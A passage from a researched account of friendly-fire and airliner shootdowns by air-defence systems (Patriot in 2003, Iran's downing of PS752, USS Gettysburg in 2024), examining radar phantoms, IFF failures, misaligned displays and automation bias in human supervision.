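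The reason the radar had locked on is less certain. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the system in automatic while they took cover, and that the system misidentified the jet as an enemy. If so, nobody was at the console to correct the label. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the pilot might have known a missile radar was tracking him without knowing it was a Patriot. The Defense Science Board says the pilot believed it was an enemy system.

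The military historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, wrote that Patriot radars had locked on to "more than a few" allied aircrews, who dropped chaff, turned hard and called frantically to radar planes for help. Like the Patriot crews, the F-16 pilot had to decide quickly whether an apparent threat was hostile. The Tornado incident had happened a day earlier, so he may have heard about it.

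### Missiles that were not there

Patriot crews had been seeing false missiles for weeks. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, was living with an American Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes soldiers watching what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

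More often, the symbol did not correspond to any aircraft. The soldiers said they had never seen such tracks before coming to Kuwait. They tried to tell the false missile tracks from real ones, and an officer sent daily reports up the chain of command. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so the crews could not practise on them.

Another Patriot battery, in Jordan, had encountered the problem before the war, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, confirms that units in different countries did not share reports of anomalies. It also says that soldiers knew very little about the data loaded into Patriot at start-up or how it affected the system's behaviour in combat. A crew could therefore be fully qualified on the console without knowing why the computer classified something as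 a missile.

At least one battery fired at a false track. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), a Military.com article on Riggs's reporting, quotes a log from the third day of the war, about 12 hours before the Tornado was hit. The battery "auto engaged a spurious track", and the missile launched before the crew could override it.

There were also earlier warnings. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports that Patriots fired at phantom targets in the 1991 Gulf War, and that in 1992 an Army official blamed electronic noise from American equipment. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

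Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a long-standing critic of Patriot, proposed a mechanism in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If two similar Patriot radars illuminate the same jet, one may also receive the other's pulse reflected off the jet. It then treats that pulse as a late echo of its own and places a false second object farther away along the same line of sight.

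In Postol's example, the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, which covers the trip out and back, so the phantom appears about 15 kilometres behind the jet. If the jet is 30 kilometres away at a height of 9 kilometres, the phantom appears 45 kilometres away at 13.5 kilometres. As the geometry changes, the phantom can appear to move far faster than the jet. Postol calculated that for some combinations of aircraft height and radar spacing, the phantom's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

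He called this a guess, and he had no recordings to test it against, but official accounts also point to interference. According to an Army history described in the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, electronic signals interfered with one another on the crowded battlefield, which may have contributed to the loss of the American jet.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

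After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby, so the computer still chose targets but could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this arrangement went wrong. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, had led the Army's review of human performance in the shootdowns.

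Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the sequence from Central Command's summary. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which gave the track the same label. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also identified a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each unit's report made the other units more confident that they were tracking a missile.

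According to Riggs's sources, the screens of the second battery, Echo, showed the missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on the battery itself. Several batteries appeared to be tracking it, and it did not resemble any of the false tracks the soldiers had learned to expect. Intelligence officers had also warned them of heavy attacks with chemical warheads in that area.

The tactical director in the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either had not known or had forgotten. The computer already had a target, so the first available launcher fired. Riggs likewise wrote in 2004 that the order set off an automated launch of two missiles. Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the F/A-18s,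 was killed.

According to the Post's account of Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. This may be a shortened description of the order to bring the launchers to ready, which had the effect of an order to fire. It could also mean that the investigators thought the director intended to fire. Hawley and Riggs's version is more likely, because they agree on the mechanism and Hawley had access to the people involved.

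Moving the launchers from standby to ready removed the only thing that stopped the computer from firing at whatever it had already labelled. The person who did this was not approving a particular target, although the standby arrangement made it look that way. The wording of the order did not make this clear to him.

The interceptor's intended target is also uncertain. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile. In 2017 Hawley said instead that interference had created a track where there was no object. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker near the target and destroys it by collision. In Hawley's account, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile that wasn't there and found White's jet. If Postol was right about the phantoms, an interceptor fired at one might well pass close to the aircraft that had produced it.

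There are no recordings to show which of these accounts is correct. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working and that soldiers had complained of frequent breakdowns. The Defense Science Board, which heard several briefings on the shootdowns, wrote more generally that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Riggs's sources weren't reliable on every detail. They told him the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, which the British Board's evidence contradicts.

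An Army board later recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement. A Patriot operator can destroy an interceptor in flight, and the board thought there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley called that judgment hindsight. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone, although *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the command found soldiers had broken standard launch procedures.

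### Two in eleven, and two in 41,000

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an article by Hawley. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly jets, which makes 18%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. The two losses can therefore look alarming or very rare:

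| Comparison | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 friendly jets in 11 engagements | 18% | Share of engagements that hit a friend |
| 2 friendly jets in 41,000 sorties | 1 in 20,500 | Losses to Patriot per coalition flight |
| 41,000 sorties to 9 enemy missiles engaged | About 4,600 to 1 | How rare real targets were |

The 18% figure fairly describes what happened when Patriot fired, but it is a poor forecast. With so few engagements, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. That calculation also assumes the engagements were independent, although the crews changed their procedures after the first mistake.

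The count of 11 may also be too low. It leaves out the launch at a spurious track, and including that would make three wrong engagements in 12, or 25%. The Defense Science Board's report lists a briefing titled "Overview of Patriot Volleys 2-15", which suggests at least 15 volleys, though several volleys could belong to one engagement. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), a short item on a *60 Minutes* broadcast, also gives three in 12, but it counts three attacks on friendly targets, probably including the F-16, at which no Patriot fired.

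The figure per sortie has the opposite weakness. Many of those flights never came near a Patriot, while others passed through the view of several batteries. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of error per observation could lead to a shootdown.

Neither figure measures how often the computer mislabelled objects, because neither includes all the false missiles that crews recognised in time, like the one in Kuwait. Riggs reported hundreds of them. The sortie count is most useful for showing how rare enemy targets were. When so few targets are hostile, even rare errors can account for many of the alarms. The Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic way of operating, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for this war.

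Patriot's success rate depends on which missiles are counted. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reported nine interceptions in nine attempts, and the Defense Science Board considered eight of them confirmed and the ninth probable. That rate leaves out the missiles that crews did not engage. The Army history described by the Arms Control Association counted at least 23 Iraqi ballistic and cruise missiles. Some were out of range or posed no threat, but Patriot shot down none of the cruise missiles.

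### Hawley's diagnosis

Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air-defence branch, asked for the human-performance review in 2004. He described the problem as keeping a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley, who traced them to decisions that people outside the crews had made years earlier.

The review called the design problem undisciplined automation. Designers had automated whatever they could without thinking enough about the job this would leave for people, which was to watch the computer and override it when it was wrong. In automatic mode, operators had few chances to influence an engagement as it developed. Their choice was more or less to let the computer run or to stop it.

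Hawley reports that a contractor's engineer told him the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few objects at that height were friendly, and commanders in a nuclear war would tolerate a high risk of mistakes. Patriot worked lower down, among airliners, friendly jets and ambiguous tracks. Hawley's studies before Patriot entered service in 1984 supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and crews were at first instructed not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles came in too fast for a person to manage each step. The Army was pleased with the results and afterwards trusted the mode more than it should have.

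The second part of the diagnosis is that people are poor at monitoring automated systems. They find it very hard to stay alert for hours when nothing happens. They also lose their feel for a situation they are no longer handling themselves, so when the computer makes a mistake, they notice late and have to catch up before they can intervene. Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise reliably in this way, and that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

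Poor training made matters worse. After 1991 the Army staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers, trained them less, and routinely reassigned them before they had mastered the job. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on rote drills over critical thinking and described a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". According to an Army briefing quoted by Government Executive, twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had left officers' skills at tracking ordinary air traffic "atrophied". Hawley's review called the result automation misuse, specifically automation bias, but did not put most of the blame on the crews, who had done what the Army taught them. Changes to training since then have been slow to work, and Pentagon testers still found the training inadequate in 2017.

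Hawley wrote a warning in 1992, and says a senior member of the investigating team told him it had predicted everything that happened. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), the report based on that warning, covers work from May to September 2004, so it cannot by itself prove how specific the original was. Hawley claims only that his field can predict the kinds of error people will make, and is very weak at predicting when or how often.

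### Software, radio replies and networks

Coyle thought that the radar was excellent and should provide enough information to tell an aircraft from a missile, but he doubted that the software used it properly. This is a strong explanation for the Tornado's misclassification, because narrower criteria might have prevented the missile label. Bad classification can't explain why the crew acted on the label, but Hawley's diagnosis can. The computer classified objects as missiles too readily, and the crew had been trained to believe it.

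IFF failures explain the Tornado shootdown at least as well. The Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the label and the launch. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed very poorly across the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Government Executive's briefing listed the failures in more detail, including transponders overloaded by the number of queries. IFF failures explain the F/A-18 shootdown less well. If the track was a phantom, a perfect reply from White's jet would have identified the jet as friendly but given the crew no information about the missile they thought they saw beside it.

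The crew that shot down the Tornado was nearly cut off from other units, whose information might have corrected its mistake. Before the F/A-18 was hit, two batteries and a command centre exchanged reports, which made them all more confident that a false track was a missile. If interference between the radars produced that track, their agreement was not independent evidence. The Defense Science Board is probably right that the air-defence network needed better links and better ways of matching tracks, though faster links alone would still have spread the false track.

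Hawley's emphasis on vigilance is a weak point in his account, because both crews were paying attention. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado saw the symbol, queried the aircraft and made a decision, and Echo Battery was on high alert. Vane's general worry about boredom followed by panic doesn't describe either night well. The claim that crews trusted the label too readily fits the Tornado case well, since their training taught them to trust it. It fits Echo only in part, because its soldiers already knew that the computer displayed missiles that didn't exist. They believed this one because it looked different from the false ones and other units seemed to confirm it, which is a sensible way to judge an alarm when the confirmations are independent.

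The launcher order fits Hawley's first point, about design, much better than it fits an explanation based on trust. The director had a safeguard and misunderstood how it worked. More scepticism about the label would have helped only before that order.

### What the crews could have known

The soldiers who fired at the Tornado could not have known that its transponder had failed. They could not see the wider air picture, and nobody had told them how broad the computer's criteria were. They did know that friendly jets were in the air, that a missing reply does not prove an aircraft is hostile, and that their own Mode 1 codes were missing. These facts gave them reason to doubt the computer's label, but whether they justified waiting depends on how likely a real Iraqi anti-radiation missile was, which the soldiers' training had not covered.

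According to Riggs, Echo Battery's operators could press a tab to see more data on a track, including whether it was moving as fast as a missile or only as fast as an aircraft. The battery fired its missiles before anyone checked. If Hawley is right that the track was a phantom, checking its speed might not have helped, because by Postol's calculations a phantom track can have the speed of a missile.

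The best evidence that a crew could resist the label comes from Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south. White's flight leader was still in the air when his F/A-18 also changed on the screen from an unknown track to a ballistic missile. Alpha Battery received orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not shoot. They were in the same army and used the same system, but they were farther from the front and had more time. Their restraint suggests that training to trust the computer did not make a shootdown inevitable, and that a few extra seconds with the right flight data could be more useful than another unit's agreement.

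The following day Echo's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, and the battery had lost contact with the command centre. It had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system enough to do so. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. If one had been a real missile, the battery would have let it through.

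## Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020: a misaligned air-defence unit

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 about three minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. The dead included 55 Canadian citizens and 30 permanent residents of Canada (Fox and Van Themsche, *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, statement for the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, 2021). The unit's radar detected the airliner, but according to Iran, the display showed it in the wrong direction, so a flight leaving Tehran's airport seemed to be coming from Iraq. The Vincennes crew, by contrast, misreported data that were displayed correctly.

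Most of what is publicly known about the operator's actions comes from Iran, whose investigators had access to the people and records involved. The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) contains their first reconstruction, and a final report followed in March 2021. A Canadian government team compared Iran's account with videos, expert advice and classified intelligence in Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). Iran did not give the team the missile unit's recordings, and outsiders cannot check the team's classified material.

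### Forty-three seconds

Five days before the shootdown, an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iran retaliated at about 02:00 on 8 January by firing some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American troops were using. It expected the Americans to strike back, so it put its air defences on their highest alert and moved mobile missile units into position around Tehran.

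One of these was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made tracked vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles. It has a crew of three or four and can hit targets 12 to 16 kilometres away. The table gives local times, with the seconds taken from Iran's final report. Some events are two or three seconds later in the 2020 report, which is within that report's three-second margin of error.

| Local time | Event |
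|---|---|
| About 00:00 | The Tor arrived west of Tehran |
| About 04:00 | The military took over approval of airliners' engine starts |
| 04:54 | The crew moved the Tor 100 metres, according to Iran |
| 05:00 to 05:39 | Four other airliners took off |
| 05:55 | Flight 752 received permission to start its engines |
| 06:07 | The Tor went from standby to operation, according to Iran |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 took off |
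| 06:13:56 | The operator detected it |
| 06:14:19 | He tried to report it to a coordination centre, according to Iran |
| 06:14:39 | He fired the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The missile exploded near the airliner |
| 06:15:09 | He fired the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The airliner hit the ground |

Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. According to the timeline, 43 seconds passed between detection and launch, including 20 after the operator tried to report the target. Hajizadeh's ten seconds may refer only to the final part of the decision.

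### How a correct echo gave a false picture

A radar on a vehicle measures the direction of an echo relative to the vehicle. To turn this into a compass bearing, the computer needs to know which way the vehicle is facing. If its idea of north is wrong by 107 degrees, the display turns every object 107 degrees around the unit's own position:

displayed bearing = true bearing + 107°

When the operator detected Flight 752, it was roughly south-east of him, at a true bearing of 143 degrees. The 107-degree misalignment made the display show it to his west-south-west, at 250 degrees. The airliner was flying north-west on a course of 309 degrees, but the same error made it appear to be flying north-east, towards Tehran, on 56 degrees (309 + 107 − 360).

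The next table assumes for illustration that the airliner was 15 kilometres away.

| | True picture | Displayed picture |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing from the Tor | 143° | 250° |
| Course | 309° | 56° |
| Position relative to the Tor | 9 km east, 12 km south | 14 km west, 5 km south |
| Angle between its course and a line straight to the Tor | 14° | 14° |

The display placed the aircraft 24 kilometres from its true position but showed its distance from the Tor, height and speed correctly. The mistake was convincing because, as the last row shows, an aircraft really was flying almost straight at the operator. The display was wrong only about where it had come from.

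The published figures differ slightly, but not enough to change the account much. Binnie (2020) noticed that the Iranian investigators wrote 52 degrees in their text but 56 on their map, and the sum above supports the figure on the map. The final report gives the alignment error as 105 degrees instead of 107.

The false direction also matched the warnings the crew had received. Hajizadeh said the air-defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night and told every unit to watch for them, although no American attack came. If the operator had a sector to guard, the misaligned display may have made it look as though he was facing Iraq. Experts who advised the Canadian team thought this could have made him focus on anything coming from there.

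### When the unit lost north

Iran says the error arose after the 100-metre move at 04:54, when the crew failed to follow the procedure for setting north. The Canadian team's experts accepted that an operator could introduce an error that large, but the team doubted Iran's explanation. The Tor would probably have driven such a short distance under its own power, and it does not normally need realigning after a move like that. It could more easily lose its orientation if a crew shut it down to carry it on a trailer. That might have happened before it arrived at midnight, but the team found nothing to confirm it.

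The timing matters because nine other airliners took off from the same airport that morning before Flight 752, four of them after 04:54 and on similar paths. If the Tor was already misaligned and its radar was on, those four would also have seemed to come from the south-west.

Iran says the unit was on standby from the move until 06:07, five minutes before Flight 752 took off. Standby usually means the radar is off, which would explain why nobody noticed the error sooner and why the operator fired at this airliner rather than one of the four before it. But it is hard to see why a crew on the highest alert would leave its radar off for more than an hour.

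The Canadian team thought the Tor had probably been operating throughout. It concluded that the crew had very likely discussed earlier flights with its command, and that command therefore missed several chances to find the error, which comparing the directions on the two displays should have exposed. Iran's own procedures make it reasonable to infer that these discussions took place, but the team published no record of any. If they did take place, then the crew let four airliners pass despite their false direction, so something else must have been different about the fifth, and the obvious candidate is a failed link to command.

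### What could have exposed the error

Height was probably the best clue on the screen that the target was not a cruise missile. Flight 752 was climbing steadily, as airliners do after take-off, while a cruise missile normally stays low to avoid radar. The misalignment did not affect measured height or speed, and the Tor can measure changes in height while it tracks a target, but the Canadian team did not know how precisely this unit displayed height or whether the operator looked at it.

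The team's report is not entirely consistent about how easily the operator should have identified the aircraft. One passage says that a Tor in good condition should let its operator tell a cruise missile from a large airliner. Another says that the system cannot easily do this by itself, which is why armies connect it to a command network that has data on civilian traffic. The size of the radar echo might have helped, but the main screen on such systems typically shows only an icon for an unidentified object.

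The airliner's transponder was working, and air traffic control received its signals until the first missile exploded, but the Tor may have been unable to query it. Russian IFF equipment can send its queries on a different frequency band from civilian transponders, so an airliner may never detect them. The Canadian team could not find out whether this Tor had IFF equipment. If it had the Russian type, the operator should have expected no reply from any airliner.

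The Tor can also carry a television camera. It was still dark, but the Aviation Safety Network's weather record shows good visibility at the airport at 05:30, so the airliner's flashing lights might have been visible. Other lights near the horizon could have made them harder to pick out.

Some armies with older missile systems draw the civilian air lanes on their radar displays by hand. On a misaligned display this could have misled the crew, because the lanes would have been drawn in the right place and the airliner would have appeared far outside them. A crew that watched for longer might have become suspicious after seeing aircraft repeatedly appear from a place with no airport.

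Neither country's account suggests that the Tor's computer labelled Flight 752 as a missile, the way Patriot's computer had labelled the British Tornado. According to the Iranian investigators, the operator analysed the information and classified the target as a threat himself. If he relied too much on any part of the machine, it was the compass direction, which his own crew was responsible for setting.

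### No answer, and no permission

The Iranian investigators say the operator sent the target's details to the coordination centre, but the message did not get through and was missing from the centre's recordings. The Canadian team could not confirm that he had sent it.

Hajizadeh suggested that the network was either jammed or overloaded. Tehran's military prosecutor, Gholam Abbas Torki, later said there was no solid evidence of a cyberattack or network disruption. The Canadian team also found no sign of jamming, and thought it more likely that the alert had produced more traffic than the network or the people at the centre could handle. But it noted that an overloaded network should have affected other missile units too, and Iran had not said that it did.

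The rules did not allow the operator to fire without an order, even if he could not reach the centre. This was control by consent, with the consent coming from a higher level. But the rule depended entirely on the operator obeying it, because the Tor could launch without any signal from higher command.

The Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without permission. It thought commanders had probably delegated authority to fire further down the chain of command than usual that night, but were very unlikely to have delegated it to a single operator. He may have feared for his own life, since an attacker usually tries to destroy air-defence units first. The team also had unconfirmed information that he might have been an instructor on the Tor. If so, inexperience would be a weaker explanation for the alignment error and the launch.

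Iran's account hardly mentions the rest of the crew. A Tor normally has a vehicle commander as well as an operator, and the Canadian team asked why nobody else in the vehicle had questioned the alignment, the identification or the launch.

### The second missile

After the first missile exploded, the Tor's radar stayed locked on to the airliner. The operator saw that the target was still flying and fired a second missile 13 seconds after the explosion, again without an order.

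Firing shoot-look-shoot rather than a salvo gave the operator a chance to reconsider between shots, but he seems to have used it only to check whether he had hit the target. The continuing track could have hinted at something larger than a cruise missile, which might not have survived the explosion, but the track would have looked much the same if the first missile had missed.

He could probably also have aborted the second missile in flight, because the Tor guides its missiles by radar all the way to the target. The display showed that the second missile had failed, but the Canadian team concluded from video that it had exploded. The Iranian investigators thought the first missile had most probably caused the damage, and nobody has established how much the second one added.

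### Why airliners were still flying

According to the final report, the Iranian military had rated in advance the risk that its own forces would misidentify an airliner. It rated the risk "very high" near the Iraqi border, "high" on four airways in the west, and "low" for departures from Tehran's international airport. Controllers began clearing the western airways at about 05:15, three hours after the attack on the bases. The airport stayed open, and 30 airliners landed or took off there that morning before Flight 752.

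The only protection for departing flights was a rule that the military had to approve each one before it started its engines. Flight 752 followed the rule, so part of the military knew about it 17 minutes before it took off. Iran has not said whether anyone told the Tor's crew or its immediate commanders. If nobody did, the approval did not help the operator recognise the aircraft.

Iran issued no warning to airlines before the shootdown. The US aviation regulator had banned American carriers from Tehran's airspace at 03:40 because of possible "miscalculation or misidentification", but Ukraine was not on its distribution list.

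The Canadian team argued that the "low" rating was wrong because Iran had placed missile units on high alert directly under the airport's flight paths. The team also noted that Iran had cleared the border airways because there would be too little time to redirect aircraft during an attack, a reason that applied to Tehran as well. Its argument that events had proved the rating wrong was weaker, since unlikely things sometimes happen and one disaster cannot prove that the risk was higher.

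A low rating may also have rested on the number of safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment, identification, communication and obedience to the firing rule each fail once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all four happen together once in 100 million times. The alert made several of these failures more likely at once. It was the reason for moving the Tor, it probably filled the network with messages, and it led the operator to expect an attack. If each safeguard fails one time in five during such an alert, all four fail together once in 625 times.

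The final report, as quoted by the Aviation Safety Network, attributes the failure of these safeguards to an "unanticipated error" in identifying threats. The military later repeated its assessment, this time including the operator's errors, and again concluded that Flight 752 had been safe to fly.

### Iran's answers and the court cases

Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the airliner, and several blamed an engine fire. Yet the pilot of another airliner had seen the missiles while approaching the airport and had told the control tower. Bulldozers were at the crash site within hours, and most of the wreckage was gone before foreign journalists arrived on 10 January. Iran admitted responsibility that evening.

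The main Canadian criticism is that Iran explained what the operator did without explaining how the military let it happen. The final report does not cover his training and supervision, the steps he took to identify the target, or what his commanders knew. Canada's safety board also objected to this omission. Transport Canada's *Background Overview of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* describes the Canadian government's efforts to close the gaps that Iran's investigation exposed in the international rules on air accidents.

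Iran maintained that military conduct was a matter for the armed forces and fell outside a civil accident investigation. It defended keeping the airspace open by citing its experience managing air traffic during the eight-year war with Iraq. Its investigators also suggested that the airline should have followed the news on social media, though they acknowledged that no other airline had restricted its flights from the airport that day.

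In 2020 the same investigators had argued persuasively that removing the people responsible would not prevent another accident if the conditions behind their mistakes remained. They said the military had since made a repeat improbable, but did not describe the changes. Without them, nobody outside Iran can judge whether another operator could make the same mistakes.

The Canadian team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown or that the operator knew he was firing at an airliner. Iran indicted ten people without naming them, and in April 2023 a military court convicted ten, giving the unit's commander the longest sentence. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice in July 2023. They also brought a complaint to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, whose council ruled in March 2025 that it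 could hear the case. Iran appealed that ruling to the International Court of Justice.

### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet flying to Grozny, in Russia, crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Kazakhstan's investigators reported in February 2025 that metal objects from outside had pierced the aircraft, but did not say where the objects had come from. That October, the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that two Russian air-defence missiles had exploded a few metres from the jet during a Ukrainian drone attack.

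Those statements do not explain what the air-defence crew saw on its display, whether a person or a computer identified the target, or who approved the launch.

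## USS Gettysburg, 2024: friendly jets taken for missiles

Three days before the Azerbaijan Airlines crash, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18F jets coming in to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet just after its pilot and weapons officer ejected, and the other narrowly missed a second jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. The crew believed they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels who had been attacking ships in the area for about a year.

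Gettysburg carried Aegis, as the Vincennes had, and its radar detected both jets, but nothing on the crew's screens showed that the jets were friendly. The equipment that should have shown this was failing, and the sailors on duty did not know it. The Navy's way of running Aegis did not prevent the mistake, though some analysts had cited it as protection against errors like those the Patriot crews made in 2003.

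The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation on 4 December 2025. According to Air Force Times, Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, the commander of another carrier strike group, oversaw it. He concluded that the crew and their commanders could have avoided the shootdown entirely.

### One night with two dates

Press accounts disagree about when the shootdown happened, mostly because of time zones. The investigation uses Zulu time, the military name for GMT, and says the cruiser fired at about 23:25 on 21 December. That was 02:25 on 22 December on the Yemeni coast, the date given in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* gives the Zulu date, while Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18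 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) gives the Zulu time but wrongly calls it local.

The table uses Zulu time. Most of it follows the chronology that Dhruv Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, drew from the redacted report for *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026).

| Zulu time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49 | Fighters took off from the carrier to defend the ships |
| 17:11 | An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar plane, took off |
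| 18:15 | Gettysburg reported that it had lost Link 16 |
| 18:17 | The strike jets took off to attack Houthi targets |
| 18:21 | The Hawkeye reported three possible cruise missiles |
| 20:03 | The strike jets reported releasing their weapons, and the Hawkeye tracked eight more threats |
| Just after 21:00 | Link 16 came back |
| 21:09 | Two ships each fired at an incoming missile |
| 21:51 | The last of the strike jets had landed |
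| 23:23 | Gettysburg detected two approaching tracks |
| 23:24 | Its crew announced an engagement and fired the first missile |
| About 40 seconds later | They fired the second missile |

Air Force Times puts both launches about a minute later, between 23:25 and 23:26. Either way, the crew fired at one of the jets only a minute or two after detecting them.

The first official statement described a single jet that had been "flying off" the carrier. The Maritime Executive reported a source's correction that two jets had been lining up to land. The one that Gettysburg shot down had been on a refuelling mission, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, though several outlets describe the jets as returning from the strike on Yemen. The difference matters because the tankers and some defensive fighters were still in the air after the strike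 jets had landed.

### How the friendly label went missing

Gettysburg's crew had several ways of recognising a friendly jet, and all of them were impaired that night.

The most direct problem was with IFF. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of intermittent faults, based on what the sailors on duty at the ship's consoles had seen. Sometimes the display showed old replies at positions an aircraft had already left. At 300 knots, the speed of the first jet, a reply one minute old would be five nautical miles behind the aircraft. At other times, the display showed no encrypted Mode 5 replies.

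A third fault affected how the ship matched replies to tracks. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) is a network that merges radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into one picture. Gettysburg's IFF sometimes failed to correlate with CEC, so the ship could receive a correct reply without attaching it to the right track. Watchstanders also reported IFF tracks that spiralled across the display, which would have made it harder to tell which aircraft had replied.

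Even with these faults, the radar could have tracked the jet's position, speed and height accurately, but the jet would have looked on the screen like an aircraft that had not answered.

Link 16 should have supplied the same information by another route. Each aircraft on the network regularly transmits its position and identity in a precise participant location and identification (PPLI) message. Investigators listed a fault with these messages among the ship's deficiencies. The link had also been dropping out for weeks, and that evening it was down for about three hours.

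The long outage covered the launch of the strike and much of its return. During that time the carrier's staff changed the plan and reassigned some of the strike jets and tankers to defend the ships. A crew with a working link would have had a better chance of following which aircraft were in the air and what they were doing. The outage ended more than two hours before the shootdown, so it cannot directly explain why the jets had no friendly label at 23:23.

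In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, proposed a common cause for some of these faults. He wrote in early 2025, before the investigation came out, and relied on unnamed sources. He said the part of Aegis connected to the IFF equipment kept holding up Mode 5 replies, PPLI messages and electronic-warfare reports. By his account, one operator aboard Gettysburg recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer.

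Two parts of Eyer's explanation have official support. Navy officials later confirmed that Aegis had a software problem involving IFF, and investigators found the PPLI fault. Eyer had also heard that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16. That report is harder to assess, because a jet that sent nothing would have looked the same to the crew as one whose messages were stuck in the ship's computer.

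The beam of the ship's main radar, the SPY-1, can harm a nearby helicopter, so the crew routinely switches off a large part of the radar's coverage when one takes off or lands. Gettysburg's helicopter was returning that night, and coverage returned to normal only shortly before the crew fired. Eyer says at least one operator had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the radar lost it. When the radar picked the jet up again, the crew mistook it for a missile.

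If that is right, someone aboard had already identified the jet correctly. A label is attached to a track, so when the track ends, the next detection can start a new track with no history. The Hawkeye might have followed the jet through the gap from above, but its radar was malfunctioning too.

### From "unknown" to "missile"

With no friendly identification, the two jets appeared on Gettysburg's screens as "unknown". According to accounts of the shootdown, people then labelled them as missiles, whereas in 2003 Patriot's computer had applied that label to the British Tornado.

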